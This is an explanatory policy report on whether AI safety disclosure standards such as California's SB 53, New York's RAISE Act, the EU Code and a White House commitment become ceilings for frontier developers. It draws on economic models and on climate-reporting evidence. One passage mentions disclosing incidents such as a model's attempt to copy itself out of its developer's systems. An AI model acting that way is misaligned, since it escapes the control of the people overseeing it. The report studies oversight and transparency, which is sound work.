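# When minimum standards for AI safety disclosure become the maximum developers do

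## What does it mean for a disclosure standard to be a floor or a ceiling?

A disclosure standard for AI safety is a published list or rule setting out what a developer should reveal about its models, their risks and its safeguards. Some standards are laws and others are voluntary, and they apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The people who draft a standard usually intend it as a floor, the least that a developer should do. It becomes a ceiling when, in practice, it is the most that a developer does, that others expect of the developer, or that anyone can require. The difference matters because much of what outsiders know about these models comes from what developers publish.

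A research paper from 2026 is a convenient small case. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list fifteen examples of what a company could reveal about internal deployment, meaning its use of its own models inside the company, for instance to do AI research or generate training data. Four of the fifteen concern capabilities, three usage, three safety mitigations and five governance. Since answering all of them would cost a company something, the paper marks four as priorities:

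- which concerning model behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' capabilities broadly differ from those of its public models
- what safety mitigations it has in place for internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods

In their impact statement, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat any paper arguing for greater standards "as a ceiling rather than a floor". They respond by stressing that their list does not name everything developers should cover and that future work should improve on it. Whether these caveats change what companies do is an empirical question.

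Suppose a developer answers the four priority questions well but none of the other eleven items. Outsiders then know that it has safeguards, how much of the training pipeline humans review, and broadly how the internal models differ from the public ones. They don't know whether anyone has tried to get around the safeguards, what tasks the models do, or whether the models run for minutes or days without human direction. They don't see benchmark scores or results from tests for misaligned behaviour, and they can't tell whether the internal models are variants of public ones or what share of the company's internal computing goes to running them. They also don't learn which uses the company prohibits, who has access, what rules and reporting channels staff have, or how the company reviews its own practices.

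Answering all fifteen questions would still leave gaps. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once and how long each has been running, but ranked these below the questions they kept. Elsewhere in the paper they argue for disclosing recent incidents, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company's systems, yet none of the fifteen questions asks directly what incidents have occurred. The four priority questions are also close to existing practice, because they were chosen for large benefit and small burden. OpenAI, for example, already publicly describes how it monitors its internal coding agents. Choosing questions this way is sensible for getting a list adopted, but it also means a developer could answer the four without doing much that is new.

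### What the main standards ask for

Developers make most of their disclosures in safety frameworks and system cards. In a safety framework, which covers the whole company, a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, including the thresholds at which it would act. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is released with a particular model and describes its tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. System cards are poorly suited to covering internal deployment, because a company may use models in its research for months without releasing anything. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report on internal deployment at least every 90 days.

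The safety framework became a common commitment at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, undertook to publish one by the next summit. The text of these voluntary commitments is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The organisations agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain how they will stay below them and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to be publicly transparent about all this, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

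Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is a way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report on each model, including how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, found that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any US state law.

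California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has two tiers of requirements (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with a new model. The seven items required in every report are undemanding, and include the company's web address, the release date and the languages the model supports. Developers with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according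 to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows much the same pattern as California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers must send the state confidential quarterly summaries about that risk. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 with SB 315. Like the other two laws, it calls for a published framework, risk assessment and mitigation, but CSIS points out that it also requires outside evaluation of models. California and New York only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

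The newest standard is the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. None of the layers includes a duty to publish, so this is a standard for practice more than for disclosure. It also has no enforcement mechanism. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce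 a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Because the minimum standards are internal, the companies will set that floor themselves.

### Where voluntary and legal standards meet

SB 53 combines company promises with legal obligations. The state chooses the ten topics, and the company decides what to say about each. For example, a large developer must explain how it defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not set them. Once the developer has published a framework, it must comply with it and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's Attorney General can therefore sue over commitments the company wrote for itself. The company can still weaken or otherwise rewrite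 the framework, provided that it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. It does so on the ground that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. How demanding the floor is then depends a good deal on what companies write and how thoroughly anyone checks it.

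Voluntary material also enters the law in other ways. A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules. A developer that declares it will follow the document then counts as complying with California's reporting duty to the extent that it does so, and breaks California law if it falls short. The fifteen questions about internal deployment could enter the law in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues wrote them partly because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose, so developers might end up using a list by four researchers to decide what goes into a legally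 required report.

Company practice also shapes statute. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. CSIS concludes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. A July 2025 amendment to SB 53 added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator, but the final text did not include it. If a legal minimum starts near current practice, the leading companies already meet most of it when it passes, and what matters is what they do afterwards.

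### Four kinds of ceiling

People use the word "ceiling" for at least four different things, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

A disclosure standard becomes a ceiling in practice when companies publish only what it lists, even though they have more information they could publish. SB 53 explicitly leaves this choice to developers, who are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

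A standard is a ceiling in expectation when customers, investors, journalists and officials give full credit for a complete set of answers and ask for nothing else. A developer with good stress-testing results might then gain nothing by releasing them, while one with bad results would not be asked about them. Some signatories of the White House commitment have tried to keep people from treating it as the limit. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta telling reporters that the agreement "isn't the only thing we will ever do".

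A standard acts as a ceiling on attention when people, including the company's own staff, stop looking for risks that it doesn't list. This kind of ceiling is harder to detect because nobody decides to withhold anything. Definitions can also have this effect. Several earlier papers defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the company that built it. A developer could apply that definition in good faith and leave out a publicly sold model that also helps train its successor. Charnock and colleagues widened the definition to include such models.

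The last kind is a ceiling in law, where nobody may demand more. Governments usually create one through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, or stricter ones. The Trump administration has recommended a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws. Such a ceiling binds governments, so companies may still disclose as much as they like. A ceiling in behaviour can also exist without one in law. California's law lets companies disclose more than it requires, but they can all choose to stop at the minimum.

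### Telling a ceiling effect from a low standard

A disclosure standard has a ceiling effect when disclosure or practice ends up lower, narrower or slower to improve than it would have been without the standard. A short system card is weak evidence of this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the standard. Developers may also publish short cards under a standard that is low but doesn't hold disclosure back.

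In a hypothetical example, a standard sets a minimum of four out of fifteen questions on internal deployment, and a year later five developers answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 12 of them. Economists call this clustering at the required level bunching, and it can appear whether disclosure rose or fell. If the developers had previously answered 0, 1, 2, 3 and 12 questions, four now answer more, and the total has risen from 18 to 28. If they had previously answered 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12, four now answer fewer, and the total has fallen from 44 to 28. Only the record from before the standard distinguishes these cases, and three tests use it.

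The most direct evidence that a standard acts as a ceiling is that companies already disclosing more than it required began to disclose less. Companies also cut disclosure for reasons unrelated to any standard, such as competition or security. The inference is stronger if the cuts came after the standard and similar companies not subject to it didn't make them too.

A company's total number of disclosures can stay the same even when it discloses less of what the standard doesn't list. For example, it might add two answers that the standard rewards and drop two that it doesn't, such as its misalignment scores and stress tests. Researchers therefore need to compare disclosures item by item. They also need to allow for disclosures that are no longer public. The internal-use summaries that developers send to California are exempt from the state's public records law, so something missing from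 a system card may have gone to a regulator instead.

Whether improvement has stopped is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it requires comparing a developer's disclosures with a trend. A developer that used to add new kinds of evidence with each model might stop adding them without withdrawing anything. Its disclosures can still lose value. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of AI research and software engineering, but warn that the most capable models may be approaching the top of the scale. Once models reach it, a company can keep publishing those scores every quarter while revealing less each time.

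If the answer to all three questions is no, the standard may still be too low to be very useful, but there is no sign that it has kept developers from disclosing more.

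## Why would a developer stop at what the standard lists?

A developer stops at the standard when answering one more question would harm it more than help it. Some answers do little harm. As Charnock and colleagues point out, developers already report RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro scores when they release a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already described in general terms how they use their models internally. Other answers may do more harm. If a developer says how much of its computing goes to internal models, competitors may learn about its research strategy or a new training run long before release. They may also speed up their own automated research in response. A developer that admits its models work with little human supervision may attract regulators. If a developer answers the least harmful questions first, each further answer will therefore harm it more than the one before.

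The gains are harder to measure in money. They include trust from governments and customers, a better reputation with journalists and recruits, and less trouble with regulators. All of these can be called credit.

### A model with four developers

Suppose four developers, A to D, each decide how many of the fifteen questions on internal deployment to answer. Answering x questions costs ½x² for A, x² for B, 2x² for C and 6x² for D, in any unit of money. The costs could differ because of staff size or how much each developer has to hide.

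With no standard, outsiders read whatever the developers publish and give 12 units of credit for each answer. B's sixth answer adds 11 to its total cost, taking it from 25 to 36, and earns 12 units of credit, so B gives it. A seventh would add 13, so B stops at six. By the same reasoning, A answers twelve questions, C three and D one.

Now someone publishes a standard of four questions, and any developer that answers at least four gets a bonus of 40 units. The effect depends on what happens to the credit developers already got for each answer. That credit could stay the same, with the bonus added on top. Or outsiders could stop reading closely and mostly check whether a developer meets the standard, so that each answer earns only 1 unit apart from the bonus.

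| Developer | Cost of x answers | No standard | Lump added to the old credit | Lump replaces most of the old credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½x² | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| B | x² | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2x² | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6x² | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total answers | | 22 | 23 | 12 |

C rises to the standard in both cases, because it was already close and the lump easily covers the extra cost. D ignores the standard in both cases, because four answers would cost it 96 units. A and B fall to the standard only when the lump replaces the old credit. In that case, a fifth answer would cost A 4.5 units and earn it 1.

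A reward for meeting a standard doesn't by itself lead developers to disclose less. A developer that would give twelve answers without a standard will still give twelve if there is a bonus for reaching four. In this model, the standard acts as a ceiling only if it changes how outsiders judge the answers beyond those four. That could well happen, because judging fifteen technical answers takes time and expertise, while a journalist or purchasing manager can quickly check whether a developer meets the standard. But this is an assumption about the audience. If readers keep rewarding extra disclosure, the middle column shows the expected results.

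A standard-setter could respond by changing the credit or the line. If the lump rises from 40 to 100, D also answers four questions and the total reaches 16, but A and B still stop at four. If the line moves up to six questions and the lump stays at 40, A and B answer six each and C drops out, so the total is 12 again. Keeping some credit for answers above the line works better on the leader. If each of those answers still earns 6 units, A gives six answers instead of four.

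Under a legal standard, the lump is the avoided penalty. During the passage of SB 53, California's lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a single penalty fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%. A smaller penalty gives a company like D more reason to ignore the standard, and it does nothing to keep a company like A above it.

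### What happens when competitors respond

Unlike the four developers above, real developers respond to each other. Economists have studied a related problem, how a minimum quality standard affects firms that compete for the same customers, and their answers depend on how the firms compete.

The most encouraging result comes from Ronnen (1991), *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*. In his model, firms compete on quality and price, and better quality carries a fixed cost, such as research. Firms want their products to differ in quality because similar products lead to a price war. A minimum standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller already meets the standard, but it improves too, to keep its product different from its competitor's. The gap in quality still narrows, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers end up better off.

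A minimum standard may raise the better firm's quality only slightly. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) gives the equations for a two-firm market of this kind, in which the cost of quality rises with its square. When the firms have identical costs and there is no standard, the better firm's quality is about 5.25 times the other's, or 126.7 against 24.1 on a convenient scale. Solving the same equations with a minimum of 30 gives a top quality of about 127.6. Raising the lower quality by 24% therefore raises the higher one by less than 1%, a small effect in the opposite direction from a ceiling. The two firms' profits fall by roughly 6% and 8%.

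*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) changes one assumption by having firms choose how much to sell, with prices adjusting to the amount on the market. In this model, a mildly restrictive minimum always reduces total welfare, the combined benefit to consumers and firms.

Valletti's result is a reason to doubt that a minimum is worth having, but it isn't evidence that minimums become ceilings, because a standard can reduce welfare without lowering quality. If the two firms in Lutz's market choose quantities instead of prices and the lower quality rises slightly, buyers gain only about 72 cents for every dollar of revenue the better firm loses. The better firm's quality barely changes, and if anything rises. Pezzino found something similar with three identical firms competing on quantity. Average quality rose after a minimum was introduced, but welfare still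 fell when all the firms were domestic.

Valletti's model also leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, which is the main reason for AI safety standards. In *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) added such a harm to the model and found that a binding minimum is again justified if the harm is large enough. Ronnen thought his results favoured standards most strongly for safety products, which also benefit people other than the buyer.

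Garella (2003) finds a real ceiling effect in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*. In his model, the two firms' products differ in quality and in ways that are a matter of taste. When one firm improves its product, the other gains less by improving its own. If a minimum standard forces the weaker firm to improve, the better firm therefore cuts its quality, and average quality can fall.

Frontier AI resembles several of these markets, so the economic models don't establish even the direction of the effect on the leaders. Developers set prices for access to their models, as in Ronnen's market, but they also commit to computing capacity well in advance, which is more like Valletti's. Their products differ in style and in what they are good at, as in Garella's. There are also more than two developers, and Pezzino notes that earlier work on price competition among more than two firms didn't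 find the rise in average quality that he found when firms compete on quantity.

A more basic problem with applying these models is that in all of them customers see and pay for quality. A bank choosing an AI supplier might care how the supplier tests its safeguards, but it probably cares more about price and performance. If few customers choose a developer for its disclosures, as in the four-developer model, a leader has little reason to disclose more when a laggard does, and the credit that matters comes from governments and the press.

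Lutz mainly wanted to show that a minimum standard can also remove a competitor. In his example, the firm with the better product has costs 50% higher than its rival's. Before any standard, its quality is about 85 and the rival's is about 21. The government sets a minimum of 43, about half of what the better firm already offers. The lower-cost firm can no longer make money at the bottom of the market, so it raises its quality to 125, and the higher-cost firm has to leave. Lutz doesn't recommend such policies, and warns that the outcome depends heavily on the exact standard and on the cost differences. A legislator who can't measure those costs has some reason to set a low minimum.

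### Holding back before the standard arrives

Companies often act while officials are still deciding what to require, and officials look at what companies do. The discussion so far has instead assumed that the standard comes first and firms react to it.

Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, started from much the same market as Ronnen and found that a minimum standard leads both firms to raise quality and increases total welfare. Their *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000) shows how timing can undo this. In that model, the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard. It uses this to get a weaker standard, and welfare falls.

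The leader can weaken a coming standard by committing to a lower quality before the regulator sets the minimum. Suppose the regulator wants both firms to stay in business. In Lutz's equations, if the leader has committed to a quality of 130, the strictest minimum under which the weaker firm can break even is about 48. If the leader has committed to only 110, the two products are closer together and competition is fiercer, so that minimum falls to about 46. The leader spends less on quality and also faces a weaker competitor. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell therefore warned about long delays between a law that calls for new rules and the rules themselves, because the delay gives the leader time to commit.

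The equivalent in AI would be a developer that could publish its stress tests but doesn't, because it expects legislators to require next year whatever the leading companies publish now. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the ones close to existing industry practice, which is consistent with this explanation.

But the pattern would look the same if no company had held anything back. Companies can get a modest law by lobbying against a demanding one, and plenty of evidence shows that they did. California's earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, drew heavy opposition from industry, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely doesn't appear in the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills that CSIS compared. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation,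 but legislators removed that requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists many changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed companies' risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. These changes to the bill's text don't show whether companies had been disclosing less than they otherwise would have.

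Legislators may also copy industry practice for reasons of their own. Companies can't easily call existing practice impossible, and a governor who has just vetoed a more demanding bill is more likely to sign one that codifies it. Showing that firms held back would require evidence from before the laws, such as internal documents about disclosures a company had prepared and then shelved while a bill was pending. It would also be suggestive if disclosure fell when a bill appeared and recovered once its text was final. CSIS wasn't looking for either kind of evidence.

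A leading company can also have a reason to do more. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator who sets a standard for cleaner technology, watches how much firms innovate, and then revises it. Because progress leads to a stricter standard, each firm has a reason to innovate slowly. But a stricter standard hurts the firms that are behind more than it hurts the leader. If the difference is large enough, the leader gains by innovating more so that the regulator will tighten the standard. A single firm, or an industry that acts as one, has no rivals to put at a disadvantage, so only the reason to go slowly remains.

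Puller gives examples of both. Critics accused American car makers of stalling in the 1970s to delay emission standards. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules than its competitors wanted.

Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) describes a clear case, the chemical company DuPont. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for a 50% cut by 1999 in production of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont was the largest producer, but its patents had expired and its margins were thin. After new scientific evidence in March 1988, it volunteered to stop producing CFCs by 1999 and sped up work on substitutes, where it had a big lead. In 1990 governments amended the protocol to end production by 2000. Lyon argues that DuPont's decision showed regulators the change was affordable more convincingly than lobbying could have.

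Lyon distinguishes between a single company that acts before the law requires it to, usually to gain an advantage over competitors, and an industry that acts together, usually to head off regulation. This gives some reason to expect less from joint commitments, like those at Seoul or the White House, than from a company that acts alone, though it is only a rule of thumb. Anthropic supported SB 53 and published its own proposal for a transparency law. It may have been trying to raise its rivals' costs or to steer legislators towards rules it could easily meet, or it may have thought such a law was a good idea. CSIS counts the proposal among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, but adds that companies may favour light frameworks because they want flexibility, not because they want to do little about safety.

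### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 gives companies another reason to promise little. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write themselves, so a company that promises more can break the law in more ways.

Suppose a developer's experts review 95% of changes to its training pipeline in most quarters, but 85% in busy ones, which are one in every ten quarters. The developer could promise to review at least 95%, to review at least 80%, or to carry out "appropriate" review, and the state would accept any of these as a description of its approach. It can expect to break the first promise about 0.4 times a year, which would cost an average of $400,000 a year if the state treated each lapse as a separate violation and won the maximum penalty every time. It would never break the second promise, and a breach of the third would be hard to prove.

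The company's practice is the same in all three cases, so a vague framework doesn't necessarily mean weaker safety. But it leaves outsiders, including the Attorney General, unable to tell a company that reviews 95% of changes from one that reviews 50%. The standard can therefore limit what companies put in writing without limiting what they do, at least at first. Later, staff who want more time for reviews will find it harder to persuade their managers if the written commitment is "appropriate" rather than "95%".

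An expected $400,000 a year is a weak incentive for a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit over a broken safety promise would also bring legal costs and bad publicity. A false statement doesn't count as a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which should make companies less nervous about describing what they have done. This protection helps less with promises about the future, because the duty to comply with the framework is separate from the ban on misleading statements.

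The rule on revisions also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that weakens its framework has to justify the change in public, while one that exceeds its promises has nothing to explain. A cautious lawyer would recommend promising little at first and then doing more.

Developers also have a reason to be specific, because vague promises don't reassure anyone. Charnock and colleagues argue that specific disclosures build trust partly because people can check later claims against them. A developer that wants a government contract, or wants to avoid stricter regulation, may gain more from a promise specific enough to be broken than from a vague one, but only if the people reading its framework notice the difference.

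A company can also defend a low level of disclosure by pointing to competitors who disclose less. In the four-developer model, the companies answer 12, 6, 3 and 1 questions before the standard, an average of 5.5. Suppose A cuts its answers from 12 to 6 and says, correctly, that it is still above average. Its cut has lowered the average to 4, so B can now cut from 6 to 5 and make the same claim. Disclosure can therefore fall across the whole group without any company misrepresenting anything.

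Written standards can encourage developers to stop at what is listed. SB 53 points companies to the industry's consensus on best practice, which doesn't yet include something only one company does. A leading company can therefore drop such a practice and still follow the consensus.

Developers who hold back because their rivals disclose less sometimes have a legitimate reason. If developer A publishes how it divides its computing between research and customers, developer B learns something useful and gives nothing in return, so how much A loses by disclosing depends on what B does. A rule that made both of them publish would remove part of the problem, which is one of the better arguments for a binding minimum.

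Comparison can also lead companies to disclose more. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to improve because they want to be seen as "best in class", especially when a competitor has publicly shown better practice. Whether comparison raises or lowers disclosure depends on which company the audience measures the others against. A ranking makes the best company the natural reference, while a checklist that every company passes makes it hard to see that any company is better than the rest.

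### Does a minimum put people off doing more?

All of these explanations assume that a company calculates what is in its interest. A psychological explanation is that people who would have done something willingly may do less of it once someone requires a minimum.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired students, giving one, the agent, 120 points and the other, the principal, none. The agent could give away any number of points, and the principal received two for each point given. Before the agent gave anything, the principal chose whether to require a small minimum. Agents said in advance what they would give with and without the minimum, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's two answers.

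Imposing a minimum generally lowered what agents gave, though it would have raised the giving of purely selfish agents, who give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when one is imposed. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they were almost equal, at about 27 and 25, because the higher minimum forced the least generous agents to give more, which made up for most of what the others withheld. Most agents who cut their gifts said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom.

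Later results were weaker. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, using 476 subjects. They again found that many people gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the original experiment this loss was large enough to make the minimum backfire overall, but in the repetitions it was usually too small to do so. The reaction seems to be real but to vary a good deal in size from one group of people to another.

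This result may not carry over to AI companies. The agents in the experiment were individuals giving away their own money, with no reputation at stake and no lawyers advising them. A company discloses partly because it expects something in return, and its board is unlikely to publish fewer test results because it feels offended by a legislature.

In one treatment of their follow-up, Falk and Kosfeld imposed the minimum of 10 themselves instead of leaving the choice to the principal. Agents gave more under that rule than when their own principal imposed the same minimum. They mainly disliked another person's decision to control them. A disclosure law that applies to every large developer is more like the experimenters' rule, but a regulator who singled out one company that had been open voluntarily would be closer to the distrustful principal.

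The effect could still matter inside companies, where individuals write the system cards. A researcher who used to add a section on odd model behaviour because she thought outsiders should know about it might stop once the document becomes a compliance form with required headings and a legal review. The company would then disclose less without anyone having decided that it should. The experiments make this plausible, but they don't show how often it happens or how many such sections researchers were adding before.

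## What did companies disclose under other voluntary reporting standards?

Frontier developers have had a common disclosure standard only since 2024. Companies in other industries have reported under voluntary standards for much longer, and researchers have checked what they published. The most useful comparisons are climate reporting, environmental reporting more generally, the UN Global Compact and the UK Corporate Governance Code, because their main purpose is to produce information. For each, the three tests for a ceiling effect are whether leading companies cut their disclosures, whether companies stopped publishing information the standard doesn't list, and whether disclosure stopped improving.

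Two other patterns can look like a ceiling effect. One is selective compliance, where companies do the easy parts of a standard and skip the burdensome ones, though they may still do more than they did before. The other is self-selection, where the companies that sign up already differed from those that didn't, and the standard itself may have changed nothing.

### Climate reporting

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The FSB's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) cover four areas:

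- governance, meaning how the organisation oversees climate risks and opportunities
- strategy, meaning their actual and potential effects on its business and financial planning
- risk management, meaning how it identifies, assesses and manages the risks
- metrics and targets, meaning the measures and goals it uses to do so

These areas contain eleven recommended disclosures, and some take much more work than others. A company can describe its board's climate committee in a paragraph, but to report on strategy it may have to do scenario analysis, which means estimating how its business would fare under different climate futures. edie's *TCFD*, a news article on the task force's last status report, mentions a survey of about 200 companies in which 90% found this somewhat or very difficult. According to InvestmentNews' *More companies embrace climate risk disclosure than actually do it*, many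 companies also worried about revealing confidential information and about the lack of standard metrics for their industries. Frontier developers have similar worries.

Companies could declare support for the recommendations without following all of them. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* examines what supporters then published. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold describe the study in an article for an investor network. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find climate-related financial information in company reports and sort it into the four areas. They trained it on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They then ran the model on six years of annual reports from more than 800 supporters, starting before the recommendations came out so that they had a baseline.

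Disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between the 2017 launch and 2020, mostly in governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies still disclosed particularly little about strategy and metrics, the two areas investors most need to judge a company's exposure. Bingler and colleagues suspect that many supporters merely rearranged information they already published to fit the new headings.

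The task force estimated an increase of 6.0 points, about three times the ClimateBERT figure of 1.9. But the task force counted whether companies addressed each item at all, and it included companies that hadn't declared support, so the two figures measure different things. The ClimateBERT figure also has no comparison group. If disclosure had fallen over the same years at similar companies that didn't support the TCFD, the TCFD's effect on supporters would be larger than 1.9 points. The ClimateBERT study also covers annual reports, so it would miss anything a company put only in a separate sustainability report.

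Disclosure grew faster later on. Markets Media, in *Majority of firms disclose climate-related risks*, cites task force figures showing that disclosure among more than 1,650 companies rose nine percentage points from 2019 to 2020, after rising four points the year before. The FSB (2022) reported that around 40% of companies met at least five of the eleven recommendations in fiscal 2021. The FSB's *2023 TCFD Status Report* (2023) put that share at 58% for fiscal 2022, up from 18% in 2020. Yet the share that met all eleven was 4% in both fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2022. Regulation Tomorrow's *TCFD 2023 Status Report* (2023) notes that 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had declared support for the TCFD, reported in line with it, or both.

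Companies did disclose more in the areas where Bingler and colleagues had found little disclosure. According to IAS Plus' *TCFD publishes its 2023 status report* (2023), disclosure grew most for climate risks or opportunities (up 26 points), board oversight (25 points) and climate targets (24 points). Climate risks and opportunities fall under strategy, and climate targets fall under metrics and targets. However, this kind of count includes a company that names floods as a risk, whether or not it estimates what they would cost.

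Some of the later growth probably came from laws, or from companies preparing for them. The UK required larger companies to report in line with the TCFD from April 2022, and the FCA's *TCFD Recommendations and Recommended Disclosures* brings all eleven items into the financial regulator's rulebook. France had required large financial institutions to report climate risks in detail since 2016. In the ClimateBERT data, French disclosure was much higher overall by 2020, and strategy and metrics were much more prominent. Bingler and colleagues take this as evidence for mandatory reporting. It is suggestive, but it comes from one country, and French companies may have differed from others for reasons unrelated to the law.

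This doesn't look like a ceiling effect, because companies kept improving and 96% of them fell short of the full list, which means it could have held back very few. Companies do seem to have complied where it took the least effort, answering the easier questions first, much as the cost argument would predict.

The evidence has two gaps. First, averages can hide cuts by the leaders. If 90 companies go from one item to three and ten go from eleven to eight, the average rises from 2.0 to 3.5 even though every leader cut back. The steady 4% at the top is only weak evidence against cuts on that scale, because the companies in that group may have changed. Second, the status reports and ClimateBERT both measure only what the TCFD lists. If a company replaced a section on a climate topic outside the four areas with a page on board oversight, both would show an improvement.

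### Environmental reporting

A company can also publish a lot and still leave out what matters most. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou call this selective disclosure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016). They measured it in 4,750 public companies across 45 countries, using data from Trucost, a research firm that estimates companies' environmental impacts.

Selective disclosure is calculated by subtracting one ratio from another. The first is the share of the pollutants and resources relevant to a company's industries for which it publishes a worldwide figure. The second is the share of the company's total environmental damage, in dollars, that those published items account for. The result ranges from close to −1 to close to 1.

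In an earlier draft of the study, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad that reports 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, and it looks more open than it is. In an extreme case, a company reports 99 of 100 items but leaves out one that does 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. It has then disclosed only about 1% of the damage, for a score of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

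One could score answers about internal deployment in the same way. Suppose thirteen of the fifteen questions have a weight of 1 each, and the two about the results of stress tests and misalignment tests have a weight of 10 each. A developer that answers only the thirteen has answered 87% of the questions but provided 39% of the weighted information, so its score is 0.47. Choosing the weights would be difficult. Trucost could draw on research that prices pollution, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas, but AI risks have no comparable price list.

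The average score was −0.10, meaning companies disclosed a slightly larger share of the damage than of the items, so the typical company wasn't hiding its worst impacts behind trivial ones. This is only partly reassuring, because companies that disclose nothing and companies that disclose everything both score zero. A steelmaker that reports only its greenhouse gases also gets a low score, because they make up most of the damage in that industry.

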